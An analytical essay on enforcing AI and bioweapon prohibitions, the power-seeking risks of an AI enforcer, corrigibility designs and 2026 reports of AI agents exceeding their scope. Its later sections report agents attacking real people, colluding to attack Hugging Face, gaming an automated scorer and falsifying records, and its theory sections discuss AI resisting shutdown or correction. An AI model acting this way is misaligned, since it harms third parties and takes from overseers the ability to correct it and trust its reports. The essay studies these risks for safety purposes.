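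Plotters who are both willing and able may be much rarer than one in a million, since many people with the motive lack the skill. The world would then be safer, but a larger share of alarms would be false. If there were one plotter in ten million people, the first arrangement in the table would flag about 10,000 innocent people for each plotter it caught. The response to an alarm therefore matters a great deal. A short call to ask what someone is doing may be tolerable at ratios that would make imprisonment monstrous.

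### Verifying an agreement about AI chips

Large AI projects allow much lighter monitoring. Baker, Kulp and colleagues concluded in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states could eventually use six largely independent methods to check large projects. One relies on security features built into chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A cheater would have to defeat several of them at once.

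The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues shows how many controls even one prohibition can require. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and move it to declared facilities. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Governments would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

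Officials would look for the chips by comparing owners' declarations with sales records, satellite images and electricity use. They might visit every aluminium smelter, because smelters use enough power to hide a large data centre. Police could also pose as buyers or sellers to catch smugglers. Many chips could be missing, since Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

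Inspectors would monitor new chips from the factory onward, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making them. In declared data centres, they could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check the results. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. With 2025 algorithms, training a model requires much faster connections than running one, so a company with slow connections could run a chatbot but not train a new one. If the inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

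Better chips could eventually replace some of the inspectors. Aarne and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip controls that could withstand a state secretly trying to cheat. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress.

At the 16-chip limit, a cluster of H100s running at a fast but realistic speed would need two years to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations, so few people would try. But a cluster of 1,000 H100s would need only 12 days, and intelligence agencies might not detect it. The agreement therefore depends heavily on sales records, informants and inspections of suspicious sites.

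Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours of a call for an inspection, and can face up to 20 inspections a year. The agreement's Executive Council has to approve each call, and the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. To partly compensate for the veto, the draft gives both countries all the information that the treaty's technical body receives, and relies on each to spy on the other. The version in *If Anyone Builds It* lets a majority of its council decide whether to inspect. Both versions let the inspected country reject individual inspectors, which could delay a visit.

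The ban on research affects people more directly. Officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum abroad. If Anyone Builds It would also let the agency monitor researchers' whereabouts. For those researchers, this is close to personal surveillance, even though the prohibition is about machines.

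### When monitoring would reach home computers

Chip monitoring works only while dangerous training needs many chips. The compute that training requires falls by a factor of *r* each year, and the smallest cluster the enforcer must watch shrinks at the same rate. A high-end gaming card has roughly a sixth of an H100's speed, so a training run that needs *n* H100s today could run on one such card, in the same time, after ln(6*n*) / ln(*r*) years.

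| H100s needed today | Years if efficiency improves 3x a year | Years if it improves 6x a year | Years if a research ban holds it to 1.2x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 48 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 6.1 | 60 |

Nobody knows which row describes the first dangerous system. The calculation also assumes that the trend continues and that a gaming card has enough memory. These assumptions may make it too pessimistic, but faster cards would shorten the times. Still, if nothing slows research, monitoring only data centres will probably be adequate for years rather than decades.

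The change could come sooner if an existing model became dangerous to *use*, because the enforcer would have to check what people asked the model to do. Scher and colleagues think such checks might become impossible as AI grows more capable.

At that point the enforcer would have to inspect home computers, ban hardware that is now legal, or accept that its prohibition no longer covers everyone. Its mandate should specify in advance which of these it allows, because an enforcer that has to decide during an emergency will probably choose the most intrusive option.

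### Monitoring without human viewers

Some people hope that AI could do the watching without any human seeing the data. This is most plausible when the enforcer has a narrow question about a machine. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The owner would later show inspectors how the model was trained, and the inspectors could rerun parts of the training to check that it produced the recorded fingerprint. If they did this on a computer that both sides trusted, the owner would not have to hand over a copy of the model. Cryptographers have likewise shown how police could find the phone numbers that appear near several crime scenes without learning any other numbers.

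Surveillance of people usually has a much vaguer target. Software can search for a known DNA sequence, but to detect someone "preparing mass destruction" it would have to judge their purpose from their ordinary life. If humans reviewed each alarm, they would see the data of almost a third of innocent people each year at the daily rate calculated above. Without that review, nobody could correct the software's mistakes before the police acted on them.

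It would also be hard to check what the software was looking for. An engineer could change the target from pathogens to protest meetings with an update, and the people wearing the cameras would not notice. To prevent this, the enforcer could publish the code and let people verify that the devices were running it. But plotters could then use the code to practise avoiding detection. As a compromise, several rival governments could examine the code in secret, though ordinary people would then have to trust those governments.

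Auditors would also need a way to count missed plots. They could stage fake plots and check whether the system detected them, but these tests would cover only the kinds of plots the auditors had thought of.

Removing human viewers would still prevent a good deal of blackmail, voyeurism and gossip, and it could protect commercial and military secrets in data centres. But people who fear how the enforcer might use its knowledge would have little reason to feel reassured, because a machine can act on a recording that no human has watched. They may also become more cautious about what they say, even if the system works as promised.

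### From a warning to an air strike

An enforcer that finds a violation should use the mildest response that will stop it in time. In the agreement by Scher and colleagues, a state that suspects another asks for an explanation. The other state must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days. If this does not settle the matter, the Executive Council can order more monitoring, demand the surrender of hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, a member state may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres.

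The draft limits this use of force. The attacker has to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping. It may not annex territory or try to change the government, and other members promise not to retaliate. However, a single state can decide to attack, and the council reviews the decision only afterwards. The state can also delay its public statement until security permits. These rules would do more to guide a careful state than to restrain one that wanted an excuse to attack.

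A country cannot easily escape enforcement by withdrawing. Under the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It*, a member that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. It could still be attacked afterwards if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence, as could states that never joined.

A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could break the training limit in 12 days. Even if other states noticed it on the first day, the five days allowed for an answer and one more for access would leave less than a week for sanctions to work. Sanctions may persuade a government to join or keep it from importing chips, but they will rarely work fast enough to interrupt a training run.

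Destruction is faster but can come too late. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, including the buried enrichment plant at Fordow. For months afterwards, the IAEA could not verify the location of Iran's highly enriched uranium. A finished AI model is easier to move than uranium because it fits on a few hard drives. Bombing a data centre can prevent training, but it cannot destroy copies of a model already stored elsewhere.

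When the threat is a small group with a pathogen, surveillance is harder than the use of force. Local police can arrest the group if they know where it is, and the enforcer needs military power only if a government protects the plotters or refuses to look for them.

### Coercing an unwilling state

The inspections of Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War show how much power it can take to disarm an unwilling state. A US-led coalition had just defeated Iraq, and the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and missiles with a range over 150 km. Inspectors from the IAEA and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, had the right to go anywhere, fly over the country, install cameras and destroy the banned items they found. Severe economic sanctions were to remain until Iraq complied.

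Iraq still obstructed the inspectors. When they found documents about the nuclear programme in September 1991, Iraqi forces detained them in a Baghdad car park for four days. Iraq denied having an offensive biological weapons programme until 1995, when UNSCOM confronted it with evidence that it had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could need. This took UNSCOM four years, even with access that almost no government would accept voluntarily. Large nuclear equipment was easier to find than fermenters that could also make vaccines, which fits the earlier comparison between the two prohibitions.

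The inspectors also could not prove that the weapons were gone. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of them in 1991 without keeping adequate records. UNSCOM withdrew in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in Operation Desert Fox, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for Protective Actions. In 2003 a US-led coalition invaded, claiming that Iraq still had prohibited weapons. The investigators it sent afterwards found no stockpiles. Because a false alarm about a state can start a war, an enforcer needs rules for closing a case as well as for opening one.

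The founders of the United Nations planned for the Security Council to have armed forces at its disposal, which member states would provide through agreements under Article 43 of the UN Charter. Military chiefs from the five permanent members tried to work out the details in 1946 and 1947, but they disagreed about the size of the force, where it would be based and whether each power should contribute equally. By 1948 the talks had failed, and no state has ever made such an agreement. The Council has instead authorised willing states to fight, as in Korea in 1950 and Kuwait in 1990.

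Even a successful Article 43 force would not have given the United Nations power over its strongest members, because each permanent member could veto its use. The MIRI draft has a similar weakness. Inspectors could install switches that disable chips remotely, but the council would need consensus to use them, so the United States or China could block their use in its own data centres. The other country would then have to attack a nuclear-armed state or accept the violation.

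The Baruch Plan was an attempt to deny great powers this protection. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch, representing the United States, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. The idea came from a report written a few months earlier by a US government committee, whose members doubted that inspectors could reliably tell peaceful national programmes from military ones. If the authority alone could run dangerous plants, any national one would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to judge its purpose. The same reasoning could apply to AI, with the enforcer owning every large data centre.

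Baruch added that no state should be able to use its veto to escape punishment. Dean Acheson, who had chaired the committee, thought that this would add nothing to the treaty and would probably lose Soviet support. Acheson seems right about the strongest states. If the Soviet Union had built bombs in violation of the treaty, the other powers could have punished it only by risking a major war, whatever the voting rules were. But without a veto, the states willing to act could at least have acted with the treaty's authority.

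The Soviet Union rejected the change to the veto. It also wanted to ban and destroy the bombs before controls took effect, while the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American approach in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

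A minimal singleton would face the same sequencing problem. It could not reliably coerce the strongest state unless that state had lost the ability to retaliate or the enforcer had weapons good enough to make retaliation hopeless. Scher and colleagues suggest building their agreement in stages, from shared information to tested inspections to binding limits, so that rivals could gain confidence before giving up much. Their agreement can stop there because it leaves the great powers armed. A singleton would require another stage, in which the strongest state, while still able to refuse, accepted a force that could defeat it.

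## Judging whether an AI enforcer would expand its power

An enforcer that could defeat the strongest state could also ignore its own mandate. Whether an AI enforcer would do so depends on its goals and how it pursues them. Several researchers have argued that an AI with almost any goal would seek power, because power would help it achieve that goal. Critics accept that power is often useful but doubt that we can infer much from this about what a particular system would do.

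### The argument from instrumental convergence

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", such as drives to survive and to acquire resources. By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed the idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same intermediate ones. The argument runs roughly as follows:

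1. An agent has a goal that extends into the future.
2. It can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to avoid destruction even if it places no value on its own survival.
3. It is more likely to keep working towards the goal if it still has it, so it has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goals.
4. Resources, knowledge and better technology make success more likely, so it has a reason to acquire them.

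Bostrom combines this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A very intelligent enforcer might therefore understand that people value their liberty and still not care.

The third step could both help and harm a minimal singleton. An enforcer that protects its goals will not abandon its short list for a grander project, but it may also resist overseers who want to correct a badly worded list. Bostrom mentions exceptions, such as an agent that might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they will trust it. Founders could demand this before they hand over power, but an enforcer that already rules has few partners it needs to convince.

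In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler reject the third step. They argue that an agent that drops a goal is not failing to take the means to it, because it no longer has that goal. If they are right, rationality alone would not make an enforcer resist correction. A designer could still make it resist by building in a strong inhibition against changing its goals, as Goertzel proposed for his AI Nanny.

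### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. They model the world as a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A reward function lists these rewards and so represents the agent's goal. The power of a state *s* measures how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

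Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V*(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent can get from *s* onwards, R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. E means the average over reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown then has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to stay there and the average reward is 1/2. A state that lets the agent settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

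The main theorem shows that agents that maximise their long-run average reward tend to end up in larger sets of possible final states. If some assignment of rewards makes the smaller of two sets best, the proof swaps the smaller set's rewards with those of matching states in the larger set, which makes the larger set best. So at least half of all the rearrangements of rewards make the larger set at least as good as the smaller one.

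For example, suppose an agent can finish in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and the rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4. There are 24 ways to assign these rewards. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, so an optimal agent avoids shutdown in the other 18, or three quarters. With 100 possible final states, each with a different reward, it would avoid shutdown in 99 per cent of assignments.

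These fractions don't measure how likely a real system is to resist shutdown. The model assumes that, unlike real AI systems, the agent always knows which state it is in and acts optimally. It also counts every rearrangement of rewards equally, although designers try to choose good ones. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They expect such agents to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but this is a conjecture, not part of the theorem.

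The more powerful option is also not always the better one. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example where one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal with a probability of only one third.

Thorstad (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland contains 12 places to count sheep, the four-state example now has 15 possible final states, and the best one is in Dreamland for 80 per cent of reward assignments. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would go there and stay. One could reply that a sensible agent would treat all 12 places as much the same, but then the number of states is also little evidence about whether it would avoid an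 ordinary shutdown.

I find no good answer to this objection when predicting how an AI with unknown goals will behave. But an enforcer's designers intend it to have a particular goal, so they can ask what that goal would reward. A goal of enforcing a prohibition would usually reward avoiding shutdown, because shutdown would leave the prohibition without its enforcer. If the designers instead gave shutdown the highest reward, the machine would try to get itself switched off, perhaps by misbehaving.

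### An order with no point of completion

Some goals give an AI very little reason to seek power. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes an AI that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing new technology would delay the delivery. An AI ordered to prevent engineered pandemics forever has more reason to seek power, because its task never ends and each additional sensor or robot might reduce the remaining risk.

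Suppose an enforcer can choose among three regimes. The percentages below are invented for illustration, and the figures for a century assume each year's risk is independent.

| Regime | Chance of success in one year | Chance of success for a century | Cost to liberty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect laboratories and DNA suppliers | 99.0% | 37% | Low |
| Also monitor everyone with biological training | 99.5% | 61% | Moderate |
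| Put cameras on everyone | 99.9% | 90% | Very high |

A maximiser, which always chooses the option with the highest chance of success, watches everyone with cameras even if this adds very little safety, because its goal does not include liberty.

A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough. If it is told to achieve a 99 per cent success rate each year, all three regimes qualify, and it has no reason to prefer inspections to cameras. But a 99 per cent chance of success over a whole century requires an annual rate of about 99.99 per cent, which none of the three reaches, so the satisficer might have to devise something more intrusive than cameras. A designer therefore has to choose the period as carefully as the percentage.

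The enforcer will choose inspections over cameras only if its order sets an explicit penalty for the loss of liberty or prohibits certain methods. The penalty has to be very large to work. If a pandemic would kill all 8.2 billion people, replacing inspections with cameras saves 74 million lives a year on average (0.9 per cent of 8.2 billion). An enforcer that counts lives will choose the cameras unless its designers tell it that the loss of liberty is worse than 74 million deaths a year, which many people would hesitate to write down.

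A flat ban on mass surveillance avoids having to decide how much surveillance a given reduction in risk would justify. But it makes the enforcer accept a higher risk of catastrophe, and it covers only the methods the drafters thought of. For example, an enforcer that may not use cameras could still pay a tenth of the population to inform on the rest.

More power may not always make an enforcer more likely to succeed. Universal surveillance might provoke sabotage or drive scientists into hiding, in which case even an enforcer that maximises its chance of success could prefer inspections. This protection would disappear once the enforcer could easily suppress the resistance.

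### An enforcer without rivals

Goertzel thinks Omohundro's argument would not apply to the AI Nanny. He reads it as a mainly evolutionary argument about AI systems that compete for survival with others of roughly equal power. The Nanny would have no such competitors unless someone got past its defences and built one, or it met alien minds. He also regards the saying that power corrupts as a statement about human psychology, and thinks an AI whose architecture inclines it to pursue certain goals would have no reason to become selfish.

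This is a good answer to the fear that the machine would turn into a human dictator, and Bostrom's warning against likening singletons to human bureaucracies supports it. But the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* requires neither selfishness nor competition. An enforcer with no rivals still faces plots, accidents and its own ignorance, and can reduce all of them by watching more people. Goertzel's exception also fits the Nanny poorly, because the Nanny has to keep competitors from ever appearing, which is itself a reason to expand.

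Having no rivals could even remove one restraint on an enforcer, its need for help from others. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, notes that philosophers have often drawn optimistic conclusions from convergence, the idea that agents with different goals have reason to do some of the same things. On one reading of Kant, for instance, people have reason to help one another because anyone with limited abilities will sometimes need help. An enforcer that can do everything by itself has much less of this reason to cooperate.

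*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives a more precise account of when an agent would prefer more power. It defines an agent's power by the range of probabilities the agent can give to different outcomes. If one option widens that range in every direction, an agent that maximises expected utility will prefer it whatever its goal, unless it is indifferent between all outcomes. But most real choices involve trade-offs, so the better option depends on the agent's goal.

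Tarsney illustrates this with two kinds of power over ten possible outcomes. The first lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3 in 12, leaving the others at 1 in 12 each. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second power, since 3 in 12 is better than 1 in 9. An agent that hates only one outcome prefers the first, since it can rule that outcome out. An enforcer with a single prohibition is much like the agent that hates one outcome. It would probably want surveillance and the ability to intervene anywhere, and would care about wealth or territory only as a means to these.

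Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts behaviour best for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. In a world of many strong powers, seeking more is risky and may not be worth it. Even near-absolute power may not tempt an agent that already expects a very good result or would have to give up a lot to get it. A minimal singleton already expects to succeed, so it has little to gain by expanding, but it would also risk little. A maximiser would expand for even a small gain if it lost nothing it valued, but not if its goal gave enough weight to the liberty that expansion would take away.

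### How much the critics establish

Gallow distinguishes the claim that power would be useful to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue. For example, he would find a billion dollars useful but does not try to become a billionaire, because it would take a lot of time and he would probably fail.

He then tests the second claim by imagining a superintelligence with randomly selected desires. In a single choice between two actions, its desires are equally likely to favour either. He does find biases towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards having more choices later, but no general bias towards survival, cognitive improvement or acquiring resources. This seriously weakens the claim that *any* superintelligence would seek power. It is less reassuring about an enforcer with an open-ended protective goal, because that goal is far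 from random.

Sharadin questions a different step in the argument that almost any agent has a reason to acquire extreme resources. The argument needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. He considers accounts based on probability and on how well an action fits the goal, and argues that neither supports the conclusion. The designer of an enforcer can ask a narrower question about one goal. If the enforcer chooses whatever makes a pandemic least likely, the designer only needs to know whether cameras would in practice make one less likely than inspections would, and they might not.

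Thorstad's other objection is that anyone predicting catastrophe has to show that an AI would want power strongly enough to disempower humanity for it. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people, fairness and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they care at least modestly about people elsewhere. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also objects that the usual scenarios assume a single optimiser with one overriding goal, whereas real motivation involves trade-offs and compromises.

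These objections are persuasive about an AI with many values. They are least persuasive about an enforcer whose designers tried to keep it minimal by giving it a single goal, because it lacks the other values that keep Thorstad out of the bank. The enforcer therefore needs a short list of things it may act on, but it probably also needs to care about many other things when it decides how to act.

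### Designs meant to remove the pressure

The simplest remedy is a bounded goal, such as keeping the risk of a pandemic below 1 per cent this year. A satisficer may stop once it expects to meet the target, but a maximiser will keep trying to become more certain that it has. If it is 97 per cent sure, it can still justify installing more cameras to become 99 per cent sure. Even a satisficer has a reason to expand if saboteurs push the risk above the limit.

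In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which limits how hard an AI searches for the best plan. The quantilizer starts from a collection of ordinary plans, such as those that human officials might propose, ranks them by expected success, and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. If a randomly chosen ordinary plan would be disastrous with probability *p*, the quantilizer's plan is disastrous with probability at most *p* / *q*. If *p* is one in a million and *q* is 1 per cent, this upper limit is one in 10,000.

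This guarantee is useful for a single decision, but an enforcer makes many, and over 10,000 independent decisions the chance of at least one disaster could reach 63 per cent. The guarantee also depends on the officials. If they often propose to widen their own powers, the quantilizer will too. A larger *q* makes the quantilizer safer but less effective, and plans that resemble ordinary human ones may not stop a saboteur with a superhuman AI.

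Impact penalties discourage an AI from having large effects. In a version that Turner helped to develop, the AI loses points whenever an action changes its ability to achieve various other goals, compared with doing nothing. Acquiring an army would change that ability a great deal, so the penalty discourages it. The penalty also discourages resisting shutdown if the overseers would have switched the AI off had it done nothing. But it discourages resisting sabotage for the same reason, because the saboteurs would have succeeded had the AI done nothing. The AI would also be penalized for stopping a war, since that is a large effect. If the designers exempt legitimate enforcement from the penalty, the AI has to judge what counts as legitimate, which is the judgement they were worried about.

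Corrigibility, meaning that an AI accepts correction and shutdown, addresses the problem more directly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the possibility of human override as a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal, but leaves open how large the effect is. Designers could remove that disadvantage by compensating the AI for being shut down, so that it expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button. Nate Soares and colleagues examined such schemes in 2015 and found that the AI would have no reason to keep the button working. It would also be indifferent to a terrorist pressing the button. If the designers give the AI a reason to guard the button, it also has a reason to keep people away from the button.

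Another approach makes the AI uncertain about what people want. In the "off-switch game", described by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot infers from a human's decision to switch it off that its plan was probably bad. Suppose an enforcer is considering whether to raid a laboratory. A justified raid scores 10 points and a mistaken one scores −50. If the enforcer is 90 per cent sure that the raid is justified, going ahead scores 4 points on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50). Letting a human who never errs decide scores 9 on average, because the human blocks only mistaken raids.

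If the human errs with probability *e* in either case, deferring is worth 9 − 14*e*, so the enforcer should defer only if the human errs less than about 36 per cent of the time. If the enforcer is 99 per cent sure, the limit falls to about 5 per cent. An enforcer much better informed than its overseers may therefore rationally conclude that it should ignore them. Its confidence may also be misplaced, and this calculation would not reveal the mistake.

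However the enforcer is made to accept shutdown, it has to distinguish its overseers from saboteurs. It could obey anyone with the right cryptographic keys, which is easy to check but lets a thief disable it. It could instead judge whether the people with the keys are acting freely and lawfully. This protects it from thieves, but lets it reject an unwelcome order by deciding that the overseers were coerced. For a minimal singleton, obeying whoever has the keys seems safer if several independent groups hold them and the enforcer may protect the keyholders but not overrule them.

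Giving the enforcer a time-limited task is a response to the first step of Bostrom's argument. If the enforcer's goal covers only what happens before the end of the year, it gains nothing from acquiring power for the following year. It still has a reason to resist shutdown during the year, although a shorter task leaves it less to gain by resisting. Goertzel's limit of 200 years is much too long to help in this way.

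A short horizon also makes the enforcer worse at its job. It would have no reason to investigate a weapons programme that needs 18 months to finish, or to preserve evidence for its successor. Saboteurs could plan for the following year. The overseers could set tasks such as "find every programme that has begun", which reward early detection without rewarding the enforcer for its own survival. But they would then have to do the long-term planning themselves and notice when the tasks stopped matching the threat.

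None of these designs removes the pressure while leaving the enforcer able to defend itself reliably. Combining them may help, since a penalty on new powers could limit the damage from a badly chosen target. An intrinsic aversion to seizing power might also help. Tarsney notes that we cannot assume an unknown AI has one, but designers could try to create it and would then need to test whether they had succeeded.

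### Whether a limited AI is easier to make safe

According to LessWrong's entry on the idea, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that building a safe nanny AI would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in building a Friendly AI, a superintelligence that reliably benefits humanity. Goertzel thinks a nanny AI would be significantly easier to build. In his view, the hardest problem is keeping an AI's goals stable while it radically redesigns itself, and a nanny AI avoids this problem because it is not allowed to redesign itself that way.

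The two sides are partly addressing different problems. A limited enforcer does not need a complete theory of a good future, and Goertzel is right that banning rapid self-improvement removes a major source of uncertainty. An enforcer that has to keep improving to stay ahead of other AI, like Neyman's night watchman, loses this advantage. But even a fixed enforcer has to interpret its orders as people intended, stay restrained when it is more powerful than its overseers, and accept correction from the right people, which are also central problems for a Friendly AI. If the enforcer has to weigh liberty against safety, it also needs to understand much of what people value. It would need less of this understanding if it only enforced a list of forbidden methods, but such a list would leave more gaps.

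Goertzel was also confident partly because he thought advanced AI would probably have explicit goals that designers could write and inspect. He conceded that an AI might be harder to limit if its designers did not understand its internal workings well, as with a close copy of the human brain. Today's leading systems are trained neural networks, so his concession applies to them more than his main argument does.

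However, these systems understand ordinary instructions far better than the machines in many early examples, which took them literally. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and explained why this would be wrong. Such systems are less likely to read a prohibition in a grossly literal way, though they may understand what people mean and still not act on it.

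Even if a limited AI is easier to build, its designers may get only one attempt. Goertzel lists the objection that someone might notice a fatal flaw shortly after the Nanny takes control, when it is too late to fix, and his entire reply is "Oops." Corrigibility would let the designers try again, but it is one of the hardest parts of the Friendly AI problem. Muehlhauser and Salamon seem to have the stronger case here, because narrowing the list of prohibitions does little to make the enforcer easier to correct.

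## Testing whether AI systems stay within an assigned scope

If designers get only one attempt at an AI enforcer, they need evidence beforehand that it will keep to its mandate. Existing AI systems provide a little of this evidence, which arguments about power-seeking cannot provide. People already set limits resembling a narrow mandate for AI agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. In 2026 several organisations recorded how often agents exceeded those limits.

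### Incidents in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes one case in its *Incident Report*. AISI asked seven models to solve a security challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs altogether. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

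Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). These rates are rough because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents reused material that an earlier agent had left.

AISI made overreach easier by giving the agents open internet access and switching off the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt also implied that the task was impossible within the rules. But agents overstepped in other runs where they had everything they needed.

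The wording of the limits matters for a minimal singleton. According to OpenAI, the test prompt listed the networks that agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but did not explain how agents could use the internet. Under a closed mandate, everything unlisted is forbidden, but some agents acted as if it were allowed. An enforcer that did the same would assume it had any power its drafters had not ruled out.

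In October, AISI and Anthropic published further analyses. AISI restarted Mythos 5 from a summary of its earlier work, and repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express's *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the rate of attacks did not fall. The model often agreed that an attack would be harmful and then went ahead. It also wrongly concluded that real targets were simulated, but never that simulated targets were real.

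Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The difference is mildly encouraging because it suggests that overreach depends on how developers train a model and is not inevitable.

A much larger incident took place at OpenAI in July. Two staff members of METR, an AI evaluation organisation, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's premises investigating it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and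 data.

Incidents show that a failure is possible, and those with real victims are hard to dismiss as artificial, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it happens. Anthropic used its model Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access, and found only four incidents of this severity, all already known to the company. That is reassuring about ordinary use. But in most of those transcripts the model probably had no reason to overstep, whereas an enforcer would encounter such reasons for as long as it operated.

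Such failures also happen outside tests. Anthropic also describes an autonomous agent that, after a software maintainer rejected its code, published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

### Overreach without a wish for power

Nothing in these reports suggests that the agents wanted power for its own sake. AISI concluded that its agent was trying to complete the assigned task. Wijk and colleagues inferred that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, because many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which does not look like self-preservation.

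This explanation is less reassuring to the designer of an enforcer than to a software company, because an ordinary agent's overreach ends with its task, while an enforcer's task is permanent. Like the agents in July, an enforcer could exceed its mandate because the permitted methods were not working, and testing only for ambition would not detect this risk.

Of the 533 agents active during the main phase of the attack, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but they expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers". This is worrying because some proposals would have AI systems check one another, and auditors that are copies of the enforcer, or closely related to it, may help it instead.

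Wijk and colleagues also found false records of some actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. But human overseers would rely on the same records, so an enforcer should not be able to alter its own logs.

These incidents cannot rule out a wish for power either, because none of the agents held authority it might have wanted to keep.

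### Staged tests

Researchers can repeat a staged test many times and change one detail at a time, which they can rarely do with an incident. But as AISI points out, testing whether a model *will* misbehave when it has the opportunity is much harder than testing what it can do.

In AISI's routine cybersecurity tests, every model sometimes tried to cheat by taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to reach its goal. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives 14.1 per cent for the older GPT-5.4. The true rates may be higher because AISI's automated monitor can miss cases.

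AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found no clear trend in how often models cheated as capability increased. A designer therefore has no reason to assume that a more capable enforcer will overstep more or less often. But the same rate of violations would do more damage if they were harder to detect. Asking the system about its violations would not solve this, since the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

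In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder tampers with software that the target relies on. With safeguards off, Astra carried out such attacks in 29.2 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026).

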